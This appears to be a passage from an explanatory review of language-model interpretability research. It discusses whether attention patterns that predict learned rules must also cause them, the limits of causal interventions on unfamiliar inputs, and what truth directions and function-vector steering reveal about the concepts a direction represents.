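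To test whether the heads caused this behaviour, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models whose heads always attended more to violations then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. But in the more common kind of head, whether violations received more attention depended on whether the string's last symbol was a violation. Models with this kind of head followed the rule more often after the intervention, so the heads had been making them follow it less often, even though the heads predicted the rule.

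The new strings are all false under the nesting rule, but the models did not improve by simply answering "false" to everything, since accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average. In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which rule each model would follow, but removing it left the model's behaviour on new sentences almost unchanged.

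### Whether prediction needs causal evidence

Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where red hair can help predict how someone responds to painkillers even though the hair doesn't cause the response. They consider predicting behaviour worthwhile whether or not the features that predict it also cause it.

Their result refutes the claim that only features the model uses can be good predictors. It doesn't show that causal evidence is useless, because the two studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which inputs one model will get wrong, while Li and colleagues predict which of two rules each model in a population has learned. The models in that population all had similar training, so an attention pattern that arises as a by-product of learning a rule can predict the rule among them. With different training, the by-product might appear without the rule,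 just as likelihood stops predicting truth when the data changes. It isn't feasible to check this for a single large model by training hundreds of copies.

A causal test that uses only familiar inputs can also be a poor guide to what happens on unfamiliar ones. In the bracket models, the intervention's effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may have backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. Finding that a feature has no effect on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that it will have none elsewhere. Forcing an attention pattern can also put the model in a state that no input produces, which makes the results on both kinds of string harder to interpret.

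Accurate predictions and successful steering are not enough to identify the concept a direction represents. A direction that tracks question difficulty could predict mistakes well without representing any variable the model needs for the answer. Steering, like patching, can succeed with a direction that mixes truth and likelihood. Failed steering doesn't rule the concept out either. The general truth direction of Ying and colleagues separated true from false in every dataset, yet steering with it slightly lowered the odds of correct answers.

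The side effects of steering can be more informative than its strength. The French words and the brackets in the "salty" example show what else the function vectors carried, which scoring only the intended answer would have missed. An obvious next test is to vary the prompt that receives the vector. If a vector represents "antonym" and nothing else, adding it should favour "sweet" in an English prompt, *doux* or *sucré* in a French one and the correct letter in a multiple-choice question. In the mixed-prompt experiment, Opiełka and colleagues varied only the prompts that supplied the vector, and always added it to open-ended questions with English examples of the target relation.
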